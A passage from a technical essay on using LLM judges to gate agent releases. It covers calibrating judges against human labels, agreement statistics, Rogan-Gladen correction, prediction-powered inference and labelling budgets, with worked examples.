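Replacing the judge model can affect results more than rewriting its prompt. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall score moved by 0.18 points, but 38.3% of the individual results changed. The gate's frozen settings should therefore include the judge's model version, prompt and output format, and both versions of the agent need the same judge. Providers may still retire a frozen model, and one that Ayyagari had planned to test became unavailable during the study. Teams that keep the full records of past runs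 can at least rescore them with the new judge.

### When the verdict is unreadable

The program that reads the judge's reply may find no usable verdict. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, this happened with about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies because the judge repeated itself until it hit the length limit, without reaching its verdict. Ayyagari had set the judge's reasoning allowance unusually low, which probably caused the problem. Requiring replies to follow a schema, which defines the fields and their permitted values, reduced the failures to almost zero. The schema kept the explanation before the verdict, so the judge could still reason first.

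Ayyagari left the unreadable replies out of the results. Software written with less care might score such a reply as zero, which the AGO gate's design rules out, or search it for the word "pass" and count "this run does not pass" as a pass. Readers of the final report would not know that the score came from a parsing error.

Leaving out unreadable replies can also distort the result if they cluster in certain kinds of case. Zhu lost 30 of 210 judged answers because the judge's output didn't contain ten clean verdicts. All 30 came from three of the 15 questions, and two of those questions each lost all 14 of their answers. If those two questions had been the only refund cases in a support agent's reference set, the report would still have given an overall pass rate, but with no evidence about refunds. Counting unreadable verdicts separately for each kind of case would reveal the gap. Ayyagari's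 full experiment also had a rule that stopped the whole run if more than 1% of the verdicts in a rerun were unreadable.

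## The view that a judge checked against people can decide

Code can't check many of the qualities a team cares about, such as whether a reply explains a refund clearly or a research summary leaves out something important. People can check these qualities, but they are slow. In the running example, the gate needs verdicts on 400 runs. If two people each read every run at five minutes a run, they would spend a combined 67 hours or so on a single decision.

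Supporters of this view would instead spend the human time checking the judge. Two people label 100 runs, which takes them about 17 hours, and the team compares the judge's verdicts with their labels. If the judge passes, it can score every later candidate until someone changes the judge.

On this view, a judge is a fair substitute for a person if it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. If two support managers disagree about one reply in ten, it would be odd to reject a judge for disagreeing with each of them at that same rate.

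### From MT-Bench to present practice

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in the MT-Bench study mentioned earlier, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Six chatbots answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, chose the better of two answers or called a tie. On first answers, with ties left out, two people agreed 81% of the time, and GPT-4 and a person agreed 85% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 63% and 66%.

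When a person disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgment. People found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some of the disagreements may therefore have been human mistakes, although people can also give up a correct answer after reading a fluent argument.

In the same study, GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from about 70% when two models were almost equally good to nearly 100% when one was far better. If a gate compares a candidate with an incumbent of similar quality, the judge's agreement with people will probably be closer to 70%.

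Raw agreement also includes agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha adjust for this, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. On MT-Bench, *Rating Roulette* (2025) calculated an alpha of 0.48 between people, despite raw agreement of 83%. Between GPT-4 and people, alpha was 0.40 and raw agreement was 67%. The gap between the two alphas may partly reflect how ties were handled, since the 83% is close to the 2023 result without ties and the 67% is close to the result with them.

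Newer judges have done well on material closer to an agent's work. For *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on writing software specifications, two people checked 852 criteria across 28 responses. They agreed with each other on 89.6% of the criteria, and a single LLM verdict agreed with a person on 89.9%. *SciIntBench* (2026) compared judges with the majority verdict of three people on about 1,000 responses to requests that tested research integrity. GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority on 90.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.5%.

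*PRBench* (2025) used such a comparison to choose a judge. On rubrics for professional work, the kappa between two experts was 0.59. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini both reached about 0.60 with the experts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.54. The researchers chose o4-mini because it was cheaper.

Anthropic similarly recommends calibrating LLM judges of agents closely against human experts, and says that occasional human review is enough after that. Its guide describes how Descript, which makes a video-editing agent, moved from manual grading to LLM judges. Descript's product team sets the criteria, and the company periodically checks the judges against people.

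A judge can match people and still be unreliable if people often disagree with each other. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a judge to classify how chatbots respond when users contradict them. On one of the distinctions, kappa was 0.52 between the judge and a person and 0.54 between two people, and the researchers concluded that much of the difficulty lay in the distinction itself. That is a reasonable defence of the judge, but a team with such a criterion should rewrite it before letting a person or a judge use it to block a release.

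### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether a judge is about as good as another person. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 examples. The test sets one person aside and checks, example by example, whether the judge or that person better matches the others. The judge gets a small allowance because it is cheaper. If, with that allowance, it does better by a statistically significant margin, it beats that person. The test repeats this for each person, and a judge that beats at least half of them qualifies as a replacement.

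*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea for teams whose labellers each see different cases. The test repeatedly draws three human labels per case, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much disagreement grows. By default, it allows a 10% increase. About 100 cases were often enough.

The researchers tried 18 models on 20 datasets. Judges passed in 35% of the 201 pairings, or 47% when each judge used its best prompt. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task. These results support checking a judge against people before letting it decide, but they also suggest a team shouldn't expect its judge to pass.

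A judge may pass a check against people on human writing but fail it on the outputs it will score. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini passed the replacement test against an expert's grades on solutions written by people but failed it on solutions written by LLMs. A calibration set for an agent's judge should therefore contain agent outputs.

The comparison with people also has to be fair. *Agentic Insight Generation in VSM Simulations* (2026) found that judges seemed to agree with experts better than two experts agreed with each other, but recognised this as an artefact of comparing the judges with the experts' average, which is less noisy than either expert alone. Comparing the judge with each person separately avoids this problem.

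### What AGO requires before a judge can block a release

The AGO gate described earlier has a complete protocol for checking its judge. Zeloni and colleagues require a team to follow it for each new area of use, since the same judge performed very differently across domains on a public benchmark. The protocol has six steps:

1. **Collect cases.** A rough check needs at least 30 labelled cases, and real decisions need 100 or more. For each quality that the judge scores, the rarer outcome must make up at least 30% of the labels. The set also includes borderline cases on purpose.
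2. **Have two people label them.** They work independently and then settle their differences. Their initial agreement serves as the ceiling for the judge.
3. **Measure agreement.** The team turns the judge's scores into pass or fail at the cut-off that the gate will use. It then reports raw agreement, kappa and the Matthews correlation, each with a 95% confidence interval.
4. **Try other cut-offs.** This shows whether a different pass mark would work better. The team also calculates how often the judge scores a good case above a bad one, which doesn't depend on any cut-off.
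5. **Start with review only.** At first, a failure from the judge can only send a case to a person. The judge may block a release once the lower end of the confidence interval is high enough and the interval is narrow enough, by limits the team has set.
6. **Repeat after any change.** A new judge model, rubric or cut-off cancels the approval.

The software calculates confidence intervals by drawing many random samples from the labelled cases, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the statistics each time. Thirty cases are enough only for a rough check because the intervals are so wide. If a judge's measured kappa is 0.74 and people pass 72% of the cases, as in the example below, the interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 1.0 with 30 cases. With 100 cases, it still runs from about 0.6 to 0.9.

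The 30% rule means that teams must look for failures. If an agent succeeds 85% of the time, a random sample of 100 runs contains only about 15 failures, half of what AGO requires. Even 30 failures give only a loose estimate of a judge's specificity. If the judge catches 27 of them, its measured specificity is 90%, but its true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 97%.

### Raw agreement, kappa and the Matthews correlation

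Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, tested models on questions about South Korean fire-safety rules. For one check, GPT-4o judged its own model's answers against the fire agency's official ones, and two of the researchers rated the same answers. The results were:

| | People say correct | People say incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge says correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
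| Judge says incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

**Raw agreement** is the share of cases with matching verdicts: 61.2% + 27.1% = 88.3%.

**Cohen's kappa** compares that share with the agreement expected by chance. If the judge and the people had kept their overall pass rates but given verdicts unrelated to each other, both would have said "correct" in 0.621 × 0.720 of cases and "incorrect" in 0.379 × 0.280. That adds up to 0.553. Kappa is the fraction of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the judge covers:

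(0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) ≈ 0.74

**The Matthews correlation** is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of verdicts, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. It runs from −1 for opposite verdicts to 1 for identical ones. The formula multiplies the two cells where the verdicts match, subtracts the product of the other two, and divides by the square root of the product of the four totals:

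(0.612 × 0.271 − 0.009 × 0.108) / √(0.621 × 0.379 × 0.720 × 0.280) ≈ 0.76

A judge that marked every answer correct would have a raw agreement of 72% here but a kappa of 0. Its Matthews correlation would be undefined because the formula would divide by zero.

Whether a kappa of 0.74 is good enough depends on how well the people agree with each other. The two researchers reached 0.88 with each other, so this judge was a worse grader than a second person would have been. In *SLR-Eval*, the average judge also reached 0.74 with people, but the two people reached only 0.75 with each other. A fixed pass mark for kappa would treat the two judges alike, although only the second meets this view's standard.

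### Errors that mostly go one way

The fire-safety judge marks 62.1% of answers correct, while people mark 72.0% correct. It passes 85% of the answers that people accept and fails 97% of those they reject, so nearly all its mistakes make the agent look worse than it is.

None of the three statistics shows this. A second judge with the same raw agreement of 88.3%, but with its mistakes split evenly between the two kinds, would report a pass rate of exactly 72.0%. Yet its kappa and Matthews correlation would both be 0.71, lower than those of the judge that is off by ten points.

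Accepting wrong outputs is more dangerous for a gate than rejecting correct ones. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 models check feedback that LLMs had written on faulty programs. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the correct outputs but typically caught fewer than 25% of the wrong ones. If 90% of an agent's outputs were correct, a judge with rates of 96% and 25% would miss three-quarters of the failures and still agree with people 89% of the time, slightly more often than the fire-safety judge.

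Supporters can answer this well by reporting sensitivity and specificity alongside agreement. AGO's rule about the rarer outcome also helps. If 30% of the cases were failures, the same lenient judge's raw agreement would drop to 75%, and the team would notice.

The team can also read the disagreements and correct the rubric. Chae and colleagues found that their judge often rejected answers for containing more detail than the short official answer. Telling the judge to accept correct extra detail might fix much of this, but the team would then have to validate the judge again.

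A strict judge can still compare two versions fairly, but only if it makes its mistakes equally often on both. Suppose a candidate is exactly as accurate as the incumbent but writes more detailed answers, so the fire-safety judge accepts 80% of its correct answers instead of 85%. Its reported pass rate would be 58.5%, which is 3.6 points below the incumbent's, so a gate that permits a drop of 3 points would reject it. High agreement with people on a calibration set can't rule out this kind of error.

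### Statistics that partly describe the sample

Labels are expensive, so some evaluators use reliability statistics from educational testing that can be calculated without them. Zhu shows why these can mislead. One of them, KR-20, measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. In Zhu's experiment with short science answers, the judge got nearly 5% of items wrong, but its verdicts gave a KR-20 of 0.522. The known correct verdicts gave 0.523, so a perfect judge would have scored almost the same.

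KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. When Zhu simulated judges with that same error rate, more varied answers raised the average KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A flawless judge scored only 0.54 to 0.68 on one other borrowed statistic and 0.75 to 0.85 on another. Zhu notes that Choi and colleagues took a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge, although reliability also depends on the samples. Zhu proposes calculating any such statistic on the correct verdicts too, and reporting the judge's two error rates, which do describe the judge.

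Agreement among several judges can't replace human labels either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made LLM judges agree more with one another, but not with people.

This objection doesn't refute the view, because AGO's protocol and the replacement tests all use human labels. But kappa changes with the mix of cases even if the judge's error rates stay the same. With the fire-safety judge's sensitivity and specificity, kappa would be 0.82 on a set where half the answers were correct and 0.35 on one where 95% were. A team should not compare kappas from sets with different pass rates, or assume the kappa from a set with many added failures applies to ordinary traffic.

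### Which people the judge agrees with

In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared one judge with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's average correlation was 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with those of the other four, so they weren't answering at random. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's did.

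The most important difference for a deployment gate is that the experts' ratings distinguished between the systems that wrote the summaries, while the crowd's did not. Labels like the crowd's would be useless for choosing between a candidate and an incumbent, however consistent they were. Narayanan couldn't determine why the groups differed. Both groups received the same instructions, but the experts rated twice and could see each other's scores the second time.

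The finding limits what it can mean to say a judge "agrees with people", so a team should report whose labels it used. Calibration labels for a support agent should come from the people who would handle complaints about its replies. Even two consistent experts may share a blind spot, which no agreement statistic would detect.

### When people change their criteria

A calibration set also assumes that people know what they want before they grade. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a prompt that extracted names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output. Five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after reading more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entries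 be proper nouns. One practitioner twice gave a bad grade to an output they considered acceptable, to be consistent with earlier grades.

The researchers call this criteria drift. They argue that people can't fully settle their criteria before grading, because grading is how they discover them. If early and late labels follow different standards, some of the judge's apparent errors come from that change. The study was small and used one task, but *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar changes among domain experts and lay users. It also raised the question of whether people were discovering what they cared about or just reacting to the outputs in front of them. In a gate, reacting to the outputs could favour the incumbent, because a rubric refined on the incumbent's runs may omit mistakes that only the candidate makes.

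Supporters can treat drift as a stage of the work, in which the team grades a first batch to discover its criteria. The team then fixes the rubric and labels a fresh set for calibration. *Thomson* (2026) recommends a similar order for expert labels, with people labeling independently before any discussion and revisiting only selected cases after the full round. Including both versions' outputs in the first batch, without telling graders which version produced each, would reduce the incumbent's advantage.

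The team should settle disagreements between its labellers before anyone sees the judge's verdicts. If people reconsider only the labels that the judge contradicts, some will change their minds, as they did in the MT-Bench study, and measured agreement will rise even if the judge was wrong.

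## The view that a judge's verdicts must be statistically corrected first

The fire-safety judge agreed with people on 88% of answers, but it marked only 62% correct, while people marked 72% correct. On this view, a team should treat the verdicts as measurements with errors it can estimate, rather than having to decide whether the judge is good enough to trust. The team uses human labels to estimate the errors, then calculates what the pass rate would have been without those errors. It applies the gate's rule to the corrected rate, allowing for the remaining uncertainty about the judge.

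A medical screening test misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones, so the share who test positive differs from the share who are ill. Rogan and Gladen published a standard correction for this in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges.

### From the judged rate to the true rate

A run that passes the judge is either a true success that the judge accepted or a true failure that it missed. If θ is the agent's true pass rate, then on average:

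judged rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives:

judged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity)

Suppose the judge in the running example has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The judged rate is then 0.6 × θ + 0.3, where θ is the true rate. An agent that failed every case would score 30%, and a perfect agent would score 90%. The two kinds of error cancel when the true rate is 75%. The judged rate is too high below that point and too low above it.

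Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

θ = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The incumbent's 85% becomes 0.55 / 0.6, or about 91.7%. The candidate's 82% becomes 0.52 / 0.6, or about 86.7%. The correction raises both scores but widens the gap between them from 3 points to 5. The team's rule allowed a drop of 3 points, so the gate promoted a candidate it should have rejected.

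The gap grows because subtracting one corrected rate from the other leaves the judged gap divided by 0.6, which is the true gap. The correction therefore can't change which version is ahead, as long as the team uses the same two error rates for both and the judge is better than chance. A team that promotes whichever version scores higher would gain nothing from it. The correction matters when the promotion rule contains a fixed number, such as a permitted drop of 3 points or a minimum pass rate of 90%.

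### How precise the corrected rate is

The team only has estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues therefore build a confidence interval from three sources of error: the *n* cases that the judge scored, the *m*₁ true successes used to measure sensitivity, and the *m*₀ true failures used to measure specificity. With *p* for the judged rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

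[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁ + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors (the square root of this variance) on either side of the estimate, with small adjustments for small samples. A weaker judge has a smaller divisor, which widens the interval. A divisor of 0.6 enlarges every error by two-thirds, and as the divisor approaches zero, the interval grows until it covers every possible rate.

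If the team has labelled 100 successes and 100 failures, the incumbent's interval runs from about 80% to 100%. Even if the judge scored an unlimited number of cases, the lower end would rise only to about 84%, because the remaining uncertainty is about the judge.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with this same sensitivity and specificity, using 1,000 judged cases and 200 labels. Their intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals built around the raw judged rate almost never did, except at a few true rates. The researchers also tested the method on human votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers. The intervals again contained the true win rates at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. That width accurately reflects the uncertainty in the data, but it makes the intervals far too wide to distinguish two similar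 versions.

The gap between two versions is less sensitive to calibration errors because the same errors affect both. With 100 labels of each kind, the divisor could plausibly range from 0.49 to 0.71, so a judged drop of 3 points would mean a true drop of 4.2 to 6.1 points. Uncertainty about the judge wouldn't explain away the candidate's drop in the running example, but chance in the choice of the 200 cases still might.

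### Which runs people should label

Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide a labelling budget. People first label a pilot set, for example 10 successes and 10 failures, which gives rough error rates. The rest of the budget then follows this ratio:

failures / successes ≈ (1/*p* − 1) × √[(1 − Sp) / (1 − Se)]

With the running example's rates, a budget of 200 labels covers about 47 failures and 153 successes. Most of the incumbent's runs are successes, so an error in the sensitivity estimate distorts its corrected rate more than an error in the specificity estimate does.

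That split is best for estimating one version's pass rate. The gap between two versions depends on the sum of the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and the best split for estimating that sum is about 121 failures and 79 successes. A team should therefore decide whether its rule will use the pass rate or the gap before it pays for labels.

Failures can be hard to find. If the incumbent truly passes 91.7% of cases, people would have to read about 560 random runs to find 47 failures. Labelling only the runs the judge marked as failures would be quicker, but it would leave out every failure the judge missed and make its specificity look perfect. The team can instead take failures from older or deliberately weakened versions of the agent, if the judge makes mistakes on those at the same rate.

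Correcting a judge's verdicts with too few labels can produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one film catalogue rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examined agents that handle customers' transactions, the judge caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns and reported no failures in one batch. Correction cannot help with that batch, because such a judge might report zero failures for either a good agent or a bad one.

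### Certifying that failures are below a limit

A team may also need to show that an agent's failure rate is below a fixed limit, regardless of how the incumbent performs. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides a test for this. In the paper, failure is the positive case, so the "true positive rate" is the judge's specificity as defined here, and the "false positive rate" is 1 minus the judge's sensitivity.

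The test starts by assuming that the agent fails at or above the limit *L*. It certifies the agent only if the judged failure rate is too low to fit that assumption. There are three steps:

1. **Convert the limit.** An agent that failed at exactly the rate *L* would have an average judged failure rate of *L*′ = (1 − Se) + (Se + Sp − 1) × *L*.
2. **Subtract a safety margin.** For a 5% risk of wrongly certifying an agent, the margin is 1.645 × √[ *L*′(1 − *L*′)/*n* + *L*² × Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + (1 − *L*)² × Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁ ].
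3. **Compare.** The agent passes if its judged failure rate is below the result.

Suppose the limit is 10%, and the judge has a specificity of 0.85, measured on 100 labelled failures, and a sensitivity of 0.95, measured on 100 labelled successes. The judge then scores 2,000 new runs. A true failure rate of 10% corresponds to a judged failure rate of 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 13%. The margin is about 3.5 points, so the judged failure rate must fall below about 9.5%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of (0.095 − 0.05) / 0.80, or about 5.6%. An agent with a true failure rate of 5.6%, little more than half the limit, would pass only about half the time.

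Most of the margin comes from uncertainty about the judge. If the team knew the judge's error rates exactly, the threshold would be about 11.8%, which corresponds to a true rate of 8.5%. Feng and colleagues call this loss the "oracle gap". In the example, 85% of the variance comes from the 100 successes used to measure sensitivity. Labelling 300 more successes would raise the true rate the test can accept from 5.6% to 7.4%, while having the judge score 20,000 runs instead of 2,000 would raise it only to 5.9%.

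The 5% guarantee is approximate and becomes more accurate as the samples grow. Feng and colleagues warn that it may not hold when there are very few labels or when failures are very rare. They also warn against using the same labels to choose the judge and to measure its errors, because the chosen judge will look better than it is.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects the judge's average error without measuring sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for machine predictions of any kind. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, set out its use with a pass/fail judge, which takes four steps:

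1. The judge scores every run.
2. People label a random sample of those same runs.
3. On the sample, the team subtracts the people's pass rate from the judge's. The result is the judge's average error.
4. The team subtracts that error from the judge's pass rate on the remaining runs.

In the running example, suppose people label 50 of the incumbent's 200 runs and pass 46. The judge passed 42 of the same 50, so its pass rate is 8 points too low. The judge passed 128 of the other 150, or 85.3%. Adding 8 points gives an estimate of 93.3%.

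A refinement called PPI++ lets the team decide how heavily to rely on the judge:

estimate = people's rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels and ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track people's, and the team can estimate that value from the sample.

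To compare two versions of an agent, people label both versions' runs on the same random cases, and the team uses those labels to correct the difference between the judge's scores for the two versions. Because the labels cover the candidate's own runs, the correction accounts for the judge's errors if it is unusually harsh on the candidate's style. A correction based on sensitivity and specificity measured last month on other agents' runs would miss those errors.

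Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples, provided the labelled runs are a random sample. Their formulas give these typical errors for the incumbent's pass rate in the running example, with 50 labelled runs and 150 others:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 8.9 points |
| PPI | 5.6 points |
| Human labels alone | 3.9 points |
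| PPI++ with the best weight | 3.6 points |

The figures are rough because a sample of 50 would contain only about four failures. Although this judge agrees with people on 88% of runs, two of the three ways of using it give less precise estimates than ignoring it, and the third is only slightly more precise.

The Rogan-Gladen correction has an advantage over PPI when the labels come from a different source than the outputs being tested. Lee and colleagues simulated an agent with a true pass rate of 50% and calibration sets with pass rates from 25% to 75%, keeping the judge's sensitivity and specificity constant. PPI gave biased estimates whenever the calibration set's pass rate differed from the agent's, but the Rogan-Gladen correction did not. A calibration set with many added failures, like the one AGO requires, would bias PPI in the same way.

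The choice therefore depends on the labels. An old labelled set with many failures suits the Rogan-Gladen correction, but only if the judge's error rates carry over to the new candidate, and they may not. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) reports results from a partly simulated benchmark of four agents. Reusing one pair of error rates gave biases of up to 24.5 points, compared with less than 0.3 points when people labelled a random sample of each agent's own runs.

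### The case against testing raw judge scores

Some researchers argue that correction should be required. Arawjo (2026) says in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that nobody should run a significance test on raw judge scores alone, however well the judge agrees with people. The paper introduces evalstats, a Python package that adds prediction-powered inference (PPI) to nine common statistical tests.

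Arawjo checked the tests by simulating comparisons in which the conditions were equal but the judge had various biases and amounts of random noise. Arawjo ran each of the nine tests on 2,046 such scenarios, with 200 repetitions of each, for about 3.68 million trials. At the usual 5% level, a sound test should give a false alarm in about 5% of trials. The corrected tests met this standard, while tests on the raw judge scores often had far higher false alarm rates.

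High agreement with people did not prevent false alarms. For ratings from 1 to 5, false alarms were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". Their rate returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For pass/fail verdicts, a higher kappa lowered the risk, but false alarms still occurred in about 37% of trials at a kappa of 0.81.

A plausible explanation is that random noise hides a judge's bias as well as real differences. Suppose a judge adds a little to the score of every long reply, and one version writes longer replies. If the judge is otherwise very consistent, the test will reliably detect that bonus and count it as a difference in quality.

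Arawjo also simulated judges without bias, and tests on their raw scores kept to the 5% rate, so raw scores don't always mislead. But the simulations show that a team can't tell from an agreement statistic whether its own judge's raw scores are safe to use, which is enough to justify the rule as a precaution.

Arawjo demonstrates the problem on 860 real essays by students learning English, on four topics. Six LLM judges scored each essay, and their average reached a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human raters on a sample of 30 essays per topic. The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.00019), but trained raters had also graded all 860 essays, and their scores showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judges had mainly overrated essays on one topic, by 0.15 points on a 5-point scale. When Arawjo applied PPI using the human scores for the 120 sampled essays, the difference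 was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

Another demonstration, with synthetic data, is closer to a deployment gate. A developer adds style rules to an interview coach's prompt to make its feedback shorter, then runs the old and new prompts on 60 practice sessions. The judge scores longer replies higher, and its raw scores put the new prompt 0.08 points behind on a 25-point scale. The developer then labels 15 outputs from each version. The judge's agreement with those labels looks excellent, at 0.83, but the PPI estimate puts the new prompt 1.43 points ahead, close to the true gain of 1.5 built into the data. A gate that relied on the raw scores could have rejected a real improvement.

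The package reports corrected statistics only when each version has at least 15 human labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. The labeled items must be a random sample, and the team must not tune the judge on them. Even then, an imperfect judge can match people on all 30 items by chance, and PPI then treats it as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding a few invented disagreements to the data to avoid this.

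### How much the judge adds

Arawjo uses a simple formula to estimate how many human labels the judge is worth:

effective labels = labels / [1 − ρ² × (1 − labels / total runs)]

ρ² is the squared correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores. Arawjo considers a judge worth using when ρ² is about 0.4 or higher, and not worth using when it is below 0.2. With 30 human labels, 300 runs scored by the judge and a ρ² of 0.4, the judge adds the equivalent of about 17 human labels.

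In the running example, the judge's raw agreement is 88%, but its ρ² on the incumbent's runs is only about 0.22. With 50 of the 200 runs labelled, the judge would add the equivalent of about 10 labels. It would help more on a larger set or one with a more even mix of successes and failures.

### Letting the judge abstain

The methods so far use every verdict and correct the total. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) instead limits the share of wrong verdicts among those the judge gives. The judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct, and the probabilities it assigns to "True" and "False" provide an uncertainty score. If the score is above a cut-off, the judge gives no verdict and the case goes to a person.

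The software sets the cut-off using calibration cases with known labels. For each possible cut-off, it counts the verdicts the judge would have given and how many of them were wrong. It then calculates the highest true error rate consistent with those counts at 95% confidence, using the exact Clopper-Pearson bound. It chooses the cut-off that admits the most verdicts while keeping this bound below the team's limit. For a limit of 10%, a cut-off that admits 100 calibration verdicts may include at most four errors, and one that admits only 29 may include none.

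Before giving up on an uncertain case, the judge searches the web and tries again, with a second cut-off. Badshah and colleagues tested this on four question sets, with four small judges and two models supplying the answers. The average error rate stayed within the limit in every combination, but the judges ruled on few answers when the limit was strict. With a limit of 20%, they ruled on 86% to 100% of answers in TriviaQA, an easier set. With a limit of 5%, they ruled on 3% to 21% of those answers and on no more than 2% in the two hardest sets. Web search often let the judges rule on many more answers. At the 20% limit, it raised one judge's share on a hard set from 7% to 82%.

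The proof of the guarantee applies to cut-offs fixed in advance, but the main method searches many pairs of cut-offs on the same data. The researchers also report a stricter version that allows for this search. The "known" labels in the main results came from another LLM comparing answers with a reference, so the guarantee covers only agreement with that model.

The biggest drawback for a deployment gate is that the team must recalibrate whenever the task, the model being judged or the judge changes, and every gate is there to test a change. A limit on wrong verdicts also doesn't ensure an accurate pass rate. If 5% of verdicts are wrong and all the errors favour the candidate, its pass rate on those cases is 5 points too high, which is more than the drop the team's rule permits. Abstention is better suited to deciding which runs a person should read.

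### When human labels alone do better

If people have to label runs anyway, a team could skip the judge and estimate the pass rate from those labels alone. Lee and colleagues compare the two options, assuming that the judge can score unlimited cases for almost nothing. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the Rogan-Gladen correction beats human labels alone only if both exceed about 85%. That threshold applies at a true pass rate of 50%, the most favourable case. At a true rate of 92%, both must reach about 94%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

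The certification example gives a similar result. With 200 labels and 2,000 judged runs, the judge-based test required a true failure rate of about 5.6%. The judge added nothing, because an ordinary test on 200 random runs labelled by people, without a judge, would certify an agent with up to 12 failures, or 6%. A very good judge is worth having, however. With a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.95, the judge-based test could accept a true failure rate of about 8%.

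PPI++ largely avoids this problem because it can give a poor judge almost no weight. In large samples, it does at least as well as using the human labels alone. The remaining risk is mostly wasted effort in building and maintaining a judge that barely changes the answer.

Human labels are by far the largest cost. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses illustrative prices of $5 for a human judgment and at most $0.01 for an LLM judge's. At those prices, the judge's 400 verdicts in the running example cost at most $4, while labelling 50 cases for both versions costs $500. A team that tested a new candidate every working day would spend about $10,000 a month on labels.

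*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a rule for dividing a budget between labels and judge scores. The share of money spent on labels should equal the share of uncertainty that comes from calibration. In the paper's experiment, which used 1,000 prompts and 50 expensive labels from GPT-5 rather than people, calibration caused about 90% of the uncertainty but took less than half the budget. If a human label costs 500 times as much as a judge's score and the two contribute similar variance, the rule calls for one label for every 22 judge scores. Human labels would still take about 96% of the budget, so a team that sees its judge as a way to avoid paying people has probably bought too few labels.

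Reusing one calibration set for many candidates spreads the labelling work across them, and the same rule then favours a larger set. But the team then also relies most on old error rates being right for new outputs. Calibrating each version separately removes that assumption but needs many more labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) did this for two conditions scored by an automatic scorer, with 48 calibration rows for each. The correction reduced the difference between them from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. According to the paper, such a correction is no substitute for comparing both conditions on the same cases (a paired audit) where that is feasible.

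Some evaluators treat the corrected figure as secondary. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, first uses code to find the violations that code can verify. A judge then reviews the remaining runs that need it, and the correction applies only to the judge's part of the total. The main results are the code-confirmed violations and the uncorrected total. The corrected total shows how much the judge's errors could change the result.

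## The view that deterministic checks should decide and the judge should advise

ScopeBench divides the work between code and a judge. Some engineers would add a rule that any candidate that fails a code check is rejected, even if the judge passes it.

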